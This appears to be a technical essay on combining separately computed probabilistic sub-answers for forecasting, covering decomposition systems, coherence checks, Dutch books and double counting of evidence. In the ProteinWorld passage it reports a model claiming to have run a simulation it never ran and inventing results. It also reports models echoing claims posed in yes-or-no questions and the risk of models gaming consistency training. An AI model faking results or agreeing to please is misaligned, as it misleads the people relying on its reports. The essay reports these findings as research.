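which is off by only 0.12. In longer chains of this kind, an estimate through m links keeps 0.8ᵐ of the true distance from 0.5. With ten links that is 11%, so the intermediate steps still beat the direct estimate, but not by much.

When Prystawski and colleagues trained models on small neighbourhoods of related variables, irrelevant intermediate variables didn't help. For strongly related pairs that had appeared together in training, direct prediction was already almost perfect, with a mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004.

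In another condition, the researchers grouped the variables by the neighbourhoods of a different network, so variables that appeared together were often only weakly related. Intermediate steps then brought no real benefit, because the model hadn't learned reliable links between variables, and no rule for combining sub-answers could have made up for this.

These results suggest that a proposer should split a question using intermediate statements that appear in the training data with the things they connect, and leave the question whole when the data cover it directly. In the dam example, debris is a good intermediate statement for a question about the gate. Weather records link the season to rain and engineering reports link debris to gates, but hardly any document links next season's climate to this particular gate.

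The proposer doesn't have to be perfect. With neighbourhood training, the variables the model generated freely fully separated the two ends only 70% of the time, yet its answers were almost as accurate as when the researchers chose the variables.

### Combining outside the model: ThinkSum

*ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that applied separate queries and a formula to language tasks. The system sends a language model many short queries in parallel, then does the probabilistic reasoning in ordinary code.

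One of ThinkSum's tasks defines two invented words. A "binne" is any furry four-legged creature and a "bam" is a simple dwelling, and the model has to work out whether a binne bam is a place for people, animals, birds or researchers. Asked directly, GPT-2 XL put the probability at 55% for people and 44% for animals. ThinkSum has the model list five examples of each word, such as cat and rabbit, or cottage and cabin. It then scores the possible endings for all 25 combinations, from "a cat cottage" to "a rabbit cabin", and averages the results. The averages were 65% for animals and 34% for people.

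Putting the same kind of examples into the prompt as text hardly changed the answer: people were still ahead, 51% to 48%. Ozturkler and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards recent text, since the examples of dwellings came last. The order of the examples does not affect the average.

They also tested puzzles about the order of five objects on a shelf. The model translated each clue into an equation or inequality. The program then substituted every possible assignment of positions, multiplied the model's probabilities for the resulting statements, and added up the products for each candidate answer. This method solved 77% of 500 puzzles. When the researchers put the translated clues into the prompt and had the model choose the answer, it solved 50%. Both methods used the same translated clues, so the comparison is unusually direct evidence that combining intermediate results with a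 formula can work better than having a model read them.

The comparison with chain of thought used a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

| Task | Chain of thought | ThinkSum |
|---|---|---|
| Order of five objects | 39% | 77% |
| Odd word out | 64% | 84% |
| Related phrases | 79% | 87% |
| Invented words | 64% | 71% |
| Recognizing unanswerable questions | 74% | 76% |

With the original GPT-3, chain of thought did better on the last task, by 70% to 54%. Ozturkler and colleagues tried only one prompt format for each method and designed the combining step for each task by hand. The models they used are also far weaker than current ones, which may solve such puzzles easily in a single trace.

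The model sometimes translated "left of" into a reversed inequality while still numbering the leftmost object as 1. Ozturkler and colleagues suggest adding a hidden true-or-false variable for whether the inequalities are reversed, and summing over both possibilities. Whichever reading makes the clues consistent would then get more probability. A combiner could treat other doubts about a query's meaning the same way, as extra statements to sum over, though each one would double the number of cases.

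ThinkSum's numbers are probabilities of text, not probabilities that statements are true. They worked as rough scores for choosing among a few answers, but a forecast about the dam would require more than that.

### Summing over factors: BIRD

A later system, from Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *BIRD*, estimates probabilities for decisions with two options, such as whether to build a charging station at a given location. It works as follows:

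1. A language model lists factors relevant to the general decision, with possible values for each. It does this before seeing the details of a particular location.
2. The program samples 128 combinations of values for the factors. For each one, the model says how likely an outcome is on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", which the program converts into a number.
3. The program fits a simple formula to those judgements. Each factor value gets its own probability p of supporting the outcome, and the probabilities for a combination are multiplied together as p₁ × p₂ × … and compared with the product of their complements.
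4. For a particular location, the model says which factor values the description implies. The program treats those as certain, gives every possible value of the other factors equal probability, and sums over the combinations.

In the third step, the probability of the outcome is the first product divided by the sum of the two products. If two factors each support the outcome with probability 0.75, the result is 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9.

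Listing the factors before seeing the details helps prevent the proposer from choosing questions to suit a conclusion. Asking about complete combinations of factors also seems to suit language models, since Feng and colleagues found that they could make rough estimates quite well when they had all the relevant information.

The main test of BIRD used 350 pairs of conditions that both supported the same outcome. People judged which condition supported it more strongly, or whether they were equal. Each system had to reproduce those judgements from probabilities it gave to the conditions one at a time. BIRD with either of two Llama models scored about 0.59 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1. GPT-4 with chain of thought scored 0.29, below the 0.33 expected from guessing.

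Simplified versions of the system show where the improvement came from.

| Method, using Llama 3.1 70B | F1 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 0.31 |
| Share of factors that support the outcome | 0.53 |
| Formula with preset probabilities of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Formula with fitted probabilities | 0.59 |

Listing the factors and counting how many supported the outcome produced about four-fifths of the gain, and the probability formula added comparatively little. The test measured only whether the probabilities were in the right order, so it can't show whether something given a probability of 0.8 happens 80% of the time.

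The results on ordinary decisions were mixed. With Llama 3.1, BIRD beat chain of thought by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points on all three test sets. With Llama 2, it beat chain of thought by 2.4 points on one set and trailed by 2.8 and 4.8 points on the others. Both tests left out cases in which BIRD couldn't connect the description to any of its factors.

BIRD also assumes that the factors are independent once the context is known, which is the mistake in the first dam calculation. If rain and the gate were factors with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.14, BIRD's sum would give 0.028. Its rule for factors that the description leaves out has a similar problem. If the description included only the jammed gate, BIRD would give extreme rain a probability of 0.5. Even with perfect judgements about each combination, it would then put the risk of an overflow at 0.5 instead of 0.71.

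### Factors that overlap

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that using more factors makes this worse. Some factors will then describe nearly the same thing, and the formula counts it several times. But with few factors, a system like BIRD often can't connect a description to any of them and has to answer "unknown".

Their system builds a large set of factors and asks a language model to group them under hidden variables. Factors in the same group are independent only once the hidden variable is known. Suppose, with invented figures, that five factors each favour an outcome with probability 0.7. If they are treated as independent, the combined probability is 0.99. If all five are signs of a single hidden variable, and that variable favours the outcome with probability 0.7, the result is 0.69. More signs of the same variable could not raise it above 0.7.

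Qiu and colleagues average this network's result with the simpler formula's, and report fewer "unknown" answers and more reliable probabilities than with direct estimates from a language model. However, the language model groups related factors, and if it misses a connection, the formula again treats them as separate evidence. The combiner's accuracy therefore depends partly on model-generated text.

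Recent forecasting systems face the same difficulty with evidence from different sources. *LEAP* (2026) asks a language model about each item of evidence in a separate call, which leaves out the other items and any running estimate. The model judges how well the item fits each possible outcome. Another call, without any evidence, provides the prior, and a probabilistic model computes the posterior. Of the systems described here, LEAP is the closest to combining independent sub-queries with a formula, though it uses an ordinary language model.

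*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) starts from a base probability, converts it to odds, and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each relevant factor. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen, divided by its probability if the event won't. The method assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is known.

The dam example shows what can go wrong when sources aren't independent. The odds of extreme rain start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. Suppose a weather service forecasts extreme rain, and such a forecast is four times as likely before a season with extreme rain as before one without. The odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. If a newspaper then repeats the forecast and the system counts it as a second source, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.8, without any new information. A call given only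 the newspaper article may be unable to detect that it is a copy.

Doing the arithmetic in code prevents some mistakes, but not these. *AlphaBet* (2026) includes guidance for forecasting agents to use code for chained conditionals, weighted scenarios and Bayesian updates, and to use only numbers they found in their research, because "a guess run through a simulation is still a guess". Many calculations built on a language model's own estimates would fail that standard. This is partly why the Scientist AI design needs a Predictor trained to estimate probabilities.

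The chain rule can account for repeated evidence. The system can ask how likely the newspaper article is given both extreme rain and the weather service's forecast, rather than given extreme rain alone. If the newspaper copies forecasts, the answer is the same with or without extreme rain, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. The query must include both documents, which makes it longer and less isolated than a call in *LEAP*. But both documents come from the outside world, and the query still contains none of the Predictor's own answers.

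## When separately computed sub-answers contradict each other

The formulas in the previous section assume that all the sub-answers come from one joint distribution and are therefore coherent. An exact posterior always gives coherent answers, because each answer is a share of the same total weight. A neural network only approximates the posterior, and its errors can make its answers to related questions contradict each other. Bengio and colleagues accept that in practice their Predictor will never be perfectly consistent. Contradictions are harder to handle when each answer comes from a separate call, because the call has no access to the answers that conflict with its own.

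### A fourth answer that doesn't fit

The Predictor's three answers about the dam were 0.2 for extreme rain, 0.5 for a gate jam given extreme rain, and 0.05 for a gate jam without it. Together they imply a 0.14 probability that the gate jams. Suppose the system also queries the probability of a jam directly, and the Predictor returns 0.30.

The first three answers could not have contradicted one another, because any three numbers between 0 and 1 describe some possible relationship between rain and the gate. A combiner that queries only the values its formula needs will therefore never find a conflict, however bad the answers are. To find one, it has to make extra calls for values it could already calculate.

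The conflict doesn't show which answer is wrong. If the system changes one answer and keeps the other three, the probability of an overflow depends on which one it changes.

| Answer to change | Value that removes the conflict | Probability of an overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Jam | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Jam without extreme rain | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Extreme rain | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Jam given extreme rain | 1.3 (impossible) | none |

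The last row does narrow the search, because it shows that at least one of the other three answers must be wrong. Even if the gate always jammed in extreme rain, the probability of a jam would be only 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.

A combiner could also mix conflicting answers without detecting the conflict. Suppose it queries the probability of extreme rain given a jam, gets the correct 0.71, and multiplies this by 0.30. The result, 0.21, makes an overflow more probable than the extreme rain it requires.

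### Bets that exploit the gap

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, although each bet looks fair by the loser's own probabilities. The idea goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926. Suppose the system will buy or sell any bet at the Predictor's probabilities. If the Predictor gives the gate a 0.30 probability of jamming, a ticket that pays 1 if it jams costs 0.30. A conditional bet works the same way, except that the buyer gets a refund if the condition is false.

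A bettor sells the system one ticket on a jam for 0.30, then buys a bet on a jam given extreme rain for 0.50, a bet on a jam without extreme rain for 0.05, and 0.45 of a ticket on extreme rain for 0.09. The table shows the bettor's gain on each bet.

| What happens | Jam ticket sold | Jam given extreme rain | Jam without extreme rain | Extreme rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain, jam | −0.70 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.16 |
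| Extreme rain, no jam | +0.30 | −0.50 | 0 | +0.36 | +0.16 |
| No extreme rain, jam | −0.70 | 0 | +0.95 | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| No extreme rain, no jam | +0.30 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.09 | +0.16 |

The three purchases together amount to buying a ticket on a jam for 0.14, which the bettor then sells for 0.30. Bets that guarantee a profit like this exist exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Incoherence matters even without gambling, because a dam owner who used 0.14 to decide on repairs and 0.30 to decide on insurance would be using two different probabilities for the same risk.

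### How often language models contradict themselves

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took questions from prediction websites and news articles, generated logically related versions, and asked a model each version separately. One of their ten checks tests the rule that the dam answers break, by comparing a direct probability with the weighted sum over two cases.

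The gain from a Dutch book is a poor measure of inconsistency, because the bettor can double it by doubling the stakes. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagined a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades, and measured the largest profit the bettor could guarantee. If a model gives a statement probability a and its negation probability b, this profit is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

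The measure is 0 when a + b = 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, the threshold for failure. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.057 because the measure penalizes errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

The table gives failure rates for o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024. It also gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). The correlations exclude forecasters that scored worse than random guessing.

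| Check | Failures, website questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, website | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and negation add up to 1 | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrases get the same answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Chain rule for two statements | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Direct answer equals the weighted sum over two cases | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

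The chain-rule check predicted accuracy far better than the other checks, perhaps because it is harder to pass by accident. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes the other three checks but fails this one, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The check that catches the dam conflict predicted accuracy poorly. Some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

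In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) report more recent measurements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. They wrote 30 scenarios based on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Ten paired an event with its negation, ten paired two phrasings of the same event, and ten covered six thresholds, such as how far Nvidia's share price might fall.

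When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and rule produced contradictions in more than half the scenarios. Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88% chance that it would not. It also gave a higher probability that Russia would control at least 75% of Donbass than that it would control at least 70%. When the questions and answers stayed in one chat, contradictions fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

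Filbry and colleagues counted any difference between answers, however small, as a contradiction. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model could have failed the test even if it was asked the same question twice. The threshold scenarios were especially strict, because one wrong ordering among 15 pairs was enough to fail. These choices may partly explain why probabilities that should add up to 1 came much closer to doing so in Potash's tests, which also used newer models and measured the size of the errors instead of counting them.

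### Coherent answers that are wrong

Filbry and colleagues also compared models' answers with a known posterior. Their test, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins with randomly generated properties. The model receives the prior, the rules linking each protein to experimental results, and the results so far in one prompt. It then gives a probability for each protein.

Without reasoning, none of the models did this accurately, even when the posterior had a simple formula. The two oldest, from 2024, did no better than chance. The newer ones often picked the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability. In one case, Gemma 4 31B gave the most likely protein a probability of 0.643 when the correct value was 0.967. With reasoning, it gave 0.967, and the newer models' average error on the simple version was close to zero.

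In the harder version, the posterior has no simple formula and has to be estimated by simulation. The table shows one example with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code | Reference posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.102 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Glycorectin | 0.008 | 0.214 | 0.216 |
| Luminase | 0.043 | 0.148 | 0.162 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.847 | 0.266 | 0.261 |

When Gemini couldn't run code, it correctly proposed a simulation, but then described running one and made up the results. Its four probabilities add up to exactly 1, so they would have passed the usual check on a set of alternatives. When it could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its average error on the hard version fell close to zero.

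A second test used the game 20 Questions, in which the model identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. With no outside posterior to compare against, Filbry and colleagues asked the model how well each animal fitted the whole list of questions and answers, then compared this with the product of its separate judgements about each question. When the model answered without reasoning, the two diverged after a few questions. Using the separate judgements to update the probabilities by Bayes' rule put at least 30 percentage points more probability on the correct animal by the end of the game. This supports isolated sub-queries, at least for models that answer immediately.

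The advantage shrank considerably with reasoning, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. Filbry and colleagues also rebuilt BED-LLM, a system that gets only narrow probabilities from a model and combines them in code. Three recent reasoning models did about as well, and sometimes better, when they handled the whole procedure in one context.

### Moving to the nearest coherent set

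A system that finds a conflict can adjust the answers until they fit together. To do this it needs a measure of how far to move each one. Richardson (2022), in *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph*, defines inconsistency as the smallest total distance between a set of stated probabilities and any single joint distribution μ. For a yes-or-no statement, the distance from a stated probability p to a new value q is the relative entropy

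D(q ‖ p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

For the dam, with equal confidence in every answer, the system looks for the μ that minimizes

D(μ(R) ‖ 0.2) + μ(R) × D(μ(S | R) ‖ 0.5) + μ(not R) × D(μ(S | not R) ‖ 0.05) + D(μ(S) ‖ 0.30).

The second and third terms carry weights because a conditional answer matters only when its condition is true. The solution changes all four answers.

| Question | Predictor's answer | Adjusted answer |
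|---|---|---|
| Extreme rain | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Jam given extreme rain | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Jam without extreme rain | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Jam | 0.30 | 0.21 |

The probability of an overflow is now 0.24 × 0.62 ≈ 0.15. The remaining distance is 0.039, nearly four times the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for failure. When every answer is given equal confidence, Richardson's measure equals the guaranteed profit that Paleka and colleagues compute.

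Richardson also allows a different confidence for each answer. If the system gives the direct answer of 0.30 four times as much confidence as the others, the probability of an overflow rises to 0.19. If it gives that answer a quarter as much, the probability is 0.12. The conflict itself gives no reason to prefer one answer, so developers need other evidence to set these confidences. They could use questions with known answers.

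Suppose we score each answer by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, and count conditional answers only when their condition is true. The adjusted answers are then guaranteed to score 0.039 more in total than the originals, whether or not extreme rain comes and whether or not the gate jams. A single answer can still get worse. If the correct probability of an overflow is 0.10, as in the original example, the adjustment has replaced a correct answer with 0.15 because of an error in the answer about jams.

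This may help explain a disappointing result from Paleka and colleagues. Their ArbitrageForecaster generates questions related to the user's question, adjusts all the answers in this way, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. Using GPT-4o mini, they adjusted for negation, paraphrase and the weighted sum over cases. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for adjustment, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

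Adjusting small groups of answers separately can also leave conflicts between the groups. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a question gets 0.5, its paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7. Adjusting each neighbouring pair gives about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase, so the two still disagree. A system can avoid this by adjusting all the answers at once, but a general method has to search over joint distributions, and the number of cases doubles with each new statement.

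Adjustment also makes the answers depend partly on the system's own output again. The probability of extreme rain rises from 0.20 to 0.24 because of the Predictor's answer about a gate, with no new information about the weather. Unlike in a reasoning trace, the change follows an explicit formula, and the system can keep the original answers for anyone who wants to check them.

### Training against inconsistency

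A training objective can reduce conflicts before anyone asks a question. Richardson shows that many standard training losses already measure inconsistency. For example, if a model gives extreme rain a probability of 0.2 and it occurs, the inconsistency between the forecast and the observation is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.6. This is also the model's log loss, the usual penalty for a probabilistic forecast. Training on data is a special case of reducing inconsistency, in which the developers place unlimited confidence in the observations and adjust only the model.

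The same measure can apply to conflicts between a model's own answers. A training program could query the model for all four probabilities about the dam, calculate their inconsistency of 0.039, and change the network's weights to reduce it. Richardson proves that adding a belief to a set can never lower its inconsistency, so extra questions can reveal more conflict but cannot hide it.

Bengio and colleagues, who include Richardson, build on this work and describe the Predictor's training as removing inconsistencies. They require an objective that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior, which is a much stronger condition than coherence. The possible repairs in this section's first table are all coherent but disagree about the overflow, so choosing between them requires the data and the prior.

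This approach suits a stateless Predictor because training stores the links between questions in the weights, so later calls can agree without seeing one another's answers. But an imperfect objective could make the answers agree on the wrong value, for example by pulling three good answers about the dam towards the bad one. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on consistency could learn to score well without becoming more accurate. They suggest choosing the checks at random, or training an adversary to find checks the model will fail. Developers could also keep some checks out of training, because a rule the model has learned to satisfy is a weaker test of its other answers.

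### What a visible conflict is worth

A model writing a reasoning trace can avoid contradictions by reading what it has already written. If it first states that the gate jams with probability 0.30, it can later put the probability of a jam without extreme rain at 0.25 instead of 0.05. Its numbers are then consistent, so a reader can't tell from them that the first one was wrong.

Something similar may explain the results of Filbry and colleagues when they kept all the questions in one chat. A model that has just given a Democrat a 50% chance of winning an election can use that answer to give the other candidates the remaining 50%. In separate chats, Gemini answered 50% and 55%. The single chat makes the second answer fit the first, but it provides no new evidence that the first was right. Filbry and colleagues tested only whether the answers agreed, so their experiment can't show which setting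 produced more accurate forecasts. They recommend keeping an explicit record of a model's beliefs so that it stays coherent across conversations, but this record would also let an early mistake influence later answers.

When isolated answers conflict, the gap between them sets a minimum for the error. Whatever the posterior probability of a jam is, either 0.14 or 0.30 must be off by at least 0.08. The Scaffold could withhold the forecast or use the Predictor's slower mode on the questions involved. But it should not treat agreement as proof of accuracy. The Predictor trained mostly on records from dry decades gave 0.1 for extreme rain and 0.25 for a jam given extreme rain. If it also gave 0.05 for a jam without extreme rain and 0.07 for a jam overall, its four answers would be coherent and still far too low on the risk of an overflow.

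## Combining sub-answers with a model that reads them

Some questions have no formula for combining their sub-answers. Suppose a town council asks whether the dam's emergency plan is good enough for the coming season. The Predictor can estimate the probability that the dam will overflow, that the sirens will work and that the evacuation road will flood, but no rule of probability turns those numbers into an answer about the plan. A system can instead give the sub-answers to a language model in a final call and have it write the conclusion.

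The sub-answers still can't affect one another, because the Predictor computes each one before the final model runs. But the final model reads the sub-answers, so the system is again conditioning partly on its own output.

Using a model that reads the sub-answers to combine them brings the evidence channel back in full. The final model receives the Predictor's numbers through the same input as the council's question and any outside documents, and it may treat them as further facts about the dam. Error contagion can also return, since any wrong sub-answer is in the input for everything the model writes. Sub-answers don't bring back commitment if they are probabilities, but the final model's own text can, because it is an ordinary reasoning trace in which 0.2 may turn into "extreme rain is unlikely".

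### Why a computed probability is not new evidence

An ideal reasoner learns nothing about the world from its own probabilities. Let D be all its data, y a statement, and q a probability it has computed from D. Anyone who has D can already work out q, so

P(y | D and q) = P(y | D).

Bayes' rule gives the same result. Given D, the reasoner would compute the same q whether or not y is true, so the likelihood ratio of q is 1.

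A reader who has never seen the rainfall records does learn something from the Predictor's 0.2, and should adopt 0.2 as well if the Predictor is accurate. But a second call that returns 0.2 again gives the reader no reason to change that estimate.

Sub-answers are useful to a limited reasoner because they save computation. Writing down that 17 × 24 = 408 adds no information to a problem that contains 17 × 24, but it makes the next step easier. Similarly, a final model whose quick guess for an overflow is 0.03 can read 0.2 for extreme rain and 0.5 for a jam given extreme rain, multiply them, and get 0.10. The model should replace 0.03 with 0.10, because the new number corrects the earlier calculation, rather than combine the two as if they were independent evidence.

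Averaging estimates from different decompositions can remove some noise, but the average of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 is still 0.10. If a final model reads these three estimates of the probability that the dam is unsafe and gives an answer below 0.08, it has treated calculation noise as evidence.

### Counting one report three times

Suppose the probability of an overflow is 10%, and an inspector then reports driftwood piling up behind the dam. Such a report is three times as likely before a season with an overflow as before one without. The correct probability is now 25%.

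| Times the report counts | Odds of an overflow | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| 2 | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 27 to 9 | 75% |

A system could reach 75% even if every sub-answer is correct. This can happen when the system includes the driftwood report in three queries, about whether the gate will jam, whether water will reach the top of the wall and whether the town will have to evacuate. The report raises all three answers, and the final model treats each one as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the final model also reads the report itself, it counts the driftwood a fourth time and reaches 90%.

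Separate calls make this mistake harder to notice. When a newspaper repeats a weather forecast, a reader can compare the two texts, but a reader who sees only a probability can't tell which documents it was based on.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compares current models' answers with the exact answers on a problem of this kind. Each of its 2,976 test cases has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that give three reports each. Each report is right 65% of the time, but reports from the same source may be right or wrong together. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide. The last column can be calculated from the others.

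| Correlation between one source's reports | Worth in independent reports | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues asked four models for the probability of the hidden fact, with and without an instruction to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Counting each source once produces about that much error on those cases, so their answers without the instruction must have been almost perfect. GPT-6 Luna followed the instruction in only 165 cases and became slightly more accurate.

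With the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse on independent reports but better on copies, where the squared distance fell by 0.030. Its typical error on copies without the instruction was therefore at least 17 percentage points, probably because it counted the copies as extra evidence.

The prompts stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were, so a strong model could calculate the answer. A final call usually isn't given either figure. Two sub-answers about the dam may rely on separate records of rainfall and gate maintenance, or both may rely on the driftwood report, and a rule for combining them that suits one case will be wrong in the other.

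Repetition alone can also make a weaker model more certain. *Pigeonholing* tested seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on four-option science questions, with answers already in the model's earlier turns. It sampled 50 replies per question and measured their entropy, which is 2 when a model picks all four options equally often and 0 when it always picks the same one. For Gemma 2 9B, entropy fell from 0.86 to 0.46 with two earlier answers, 0.20 with five and 0 with ten. The earlier answers contained no arguments or new facts, and the models became more certain whether those answers were right or wrong.

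### Wrong answers in the input

*Contextual Drag* tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks, with one or two wrong solutions in the input and an instruction to check each solution before writing a new one. On competition mathematics, accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in most of the open models, and stronger models lost less. On problems from one 2025 competition, a single wrong solution lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 91% to 85% and left Gemini 3 Pro's at 99%.

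Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy on most tasks. In a puzzle where the researchers could compare the structure of solutions, attempts made after seeing the wrong solution were closer to it than attempts made without seeing it. The models reused parts of its method as well as its final answer.

Another experiment in the same paper comes close to comparing a model that reads earlier answers with a fixed formula. GPT-OSS-20B either revised its previous solution over several rounds or produced separate solutions and took a majority vote. Accuracy fell with more revision and rose with more votes. The vote is a fixed rule that generates no new text, so a bad solution counted as one vote and could not influence the others.

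These results probably overstate the danger of having a model read sub-answers. The researchers chose problems that good models sometimes fail, and they supplied only wrong solutions in the main test, although correct solutions usually help. A wrong probability for one part of a question also gives a model much less to imitate than a complete wrong solution.

Who supposedly gave the wrong answer seems to matter less than one might expect. *Pigeonholing* tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with mistakes presented either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestion. Accuracy on coding problems fell by an average of 36% when the mistakes were attributed to the model and 45% when they were attributed to the user. On spatial mathematics problems, it fell by 37% and 39%. On controversial questions, however, the models changed sides more often to match their own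 supposed earlier reply (28%) than to match the user (18%).

Errors are especially persuasive when the reader would have made them too. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable a model found various answers, then showed it one of them as the output of a tool or the opinion of a user. They ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. Their results fit a simple rule:

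log-odds afterwards = w × log-odds before + the pull of the proposed answer.

Bayes' rule requires w = 1, because the model's earlier support for an answer should count exactly once. On arithmetic problems, w was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave their earlier estimates too little weight rather than counting them twice. For example, when w is 0.4, a wrong answer that a model puts at odds of 1 to 99 against the right one starts from about 1 to 6, before the proposal has any effect. A mistake the model was already inclined to make, at odds of 1 to 9, starts from about 1 to 2.4, so the proposal needs to add only a little support for the model to prefer it.

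This is a problem if the same network answers the sub-queries and writes the conclusion, since it will often treat its own wrong sub-answers as plausible. Using a different model for the final call might help, although models trained on similar text also share errors. Asking the final model to check each sub-answer is not enough. On logic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when checking was their only task.

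Training can reduce these effects. *Contextual Drag* trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found an error in a supplied solution. On one set of competition problems, this raised its accuracy with a wrong solution in the input from 18% to 41%. The untrained model scored 52% with no solution in the input. The training also made the model worse at using correct solutions.

### Drift while writing the conclusion

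A final model may move away from good sub-answers as it writes. A Bayesian reasoner can't predict whether its probability for a statement will rise or fall, because if it expected a rise, it would already have raised the probability. So, for any current probability b,

E[change in b | b] = 0.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used this to test six models on forecasts, debate topics and decisions about research papers. Another model scored the probability expressed at each step of the reasoning, and the researchers fitted a line relating each change in probability to the probability before it. For a Bayesian, the slope would be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 chain-of-thought settings, which means that high probabilities tended to rise relative to low ones. The slope averaged 0.10 on debate topics and 0.04 on forecasts. At 0.10, a probability 30 points above the average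 tended to move another 3 points above it at the next step.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scores may be imprecise. But random scoring errors would tend to lower the slope, so they are unlikely to explain the result.

The same test could reveal drift in a final call. But a move towards 0 or 1 may be correct, because sub-answers can fix a direct estimate that was too close to 50%. Developers would need questions with known outcomes to distinguish these corrections from double counting.

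### Checking a draft in separate calls

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested an early method that uses separate calls and a final call that reads their outputs. Llama 65B wrote a draft, wrote questions to check its facts, answered them, and then read the draft and the answers to write a revision. The researchers varied what the model could read while it answered the questions. They scored lists by precision, the share of listed names that were correct, and biographies by FactScore, an automatic estimate of the percentage of correct facts.

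| What the model read while checking | Wikidata lists | Wikipedia category lists | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.17 | 0.12 | 55.9 |
| The draft, the questions and earlier answers | 0.29 | 0.15 | 60.8 |
| All the questions, without the draft | 0.36 | 0.21 | not tested |
| One question per call | 0.32 | 0.22 | 63.7 |
| One question per call, then a separate comparison of each answer with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

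Hiding the draft clearly helped on the lists. Also hiding the other questions and answers made little difference, and the gap between 0.36 and 0.32 may be chance because each list task had fewer than 60 test questions. In the biographies, the comparison step gave the largest gain. Each call in that step checked one answer against the draft and reported any conflict before the final revision. This suggests that a final reader does better when other calls have already compared the individual answers with the draft.

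The method also removed correct material. On the Wikidata lists, the version with the highest precision cut the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but the number of correct names fell from 0.59 to 0.38.

A question can also reintroduce the draft's claim by restating it. On the category lists, open questions such as "Where was this person born?" led to a precision of 0.22, compared with 0.19 for yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in examples from ChatGPT that the model tended to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question stated. The Predictor's sub-queries are all true-or-false statements, so an ordinary language model used as the Predictor could have the same bias.

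Llama 65B is far weaker than current models, so the exact scores matter less now than the comparison between versions. Isolating the calls can't remove errors they all share. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model that checks itself without outside data may confirm a wrong answer.

### Limiting what the final model can take from its inputs

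A system can give the final model probabilities instead of prose. "Extreme rain: 0.2" contains no argument to continue or method to reuse. But even a short input can influence the model, since Armstrong shifted models' later answers by changing a single Yes or No. Probabilities also leave out the reasons behind them, which the council may need when it judges an emergency plan. None of these experiments directly compared probabilities with prose.

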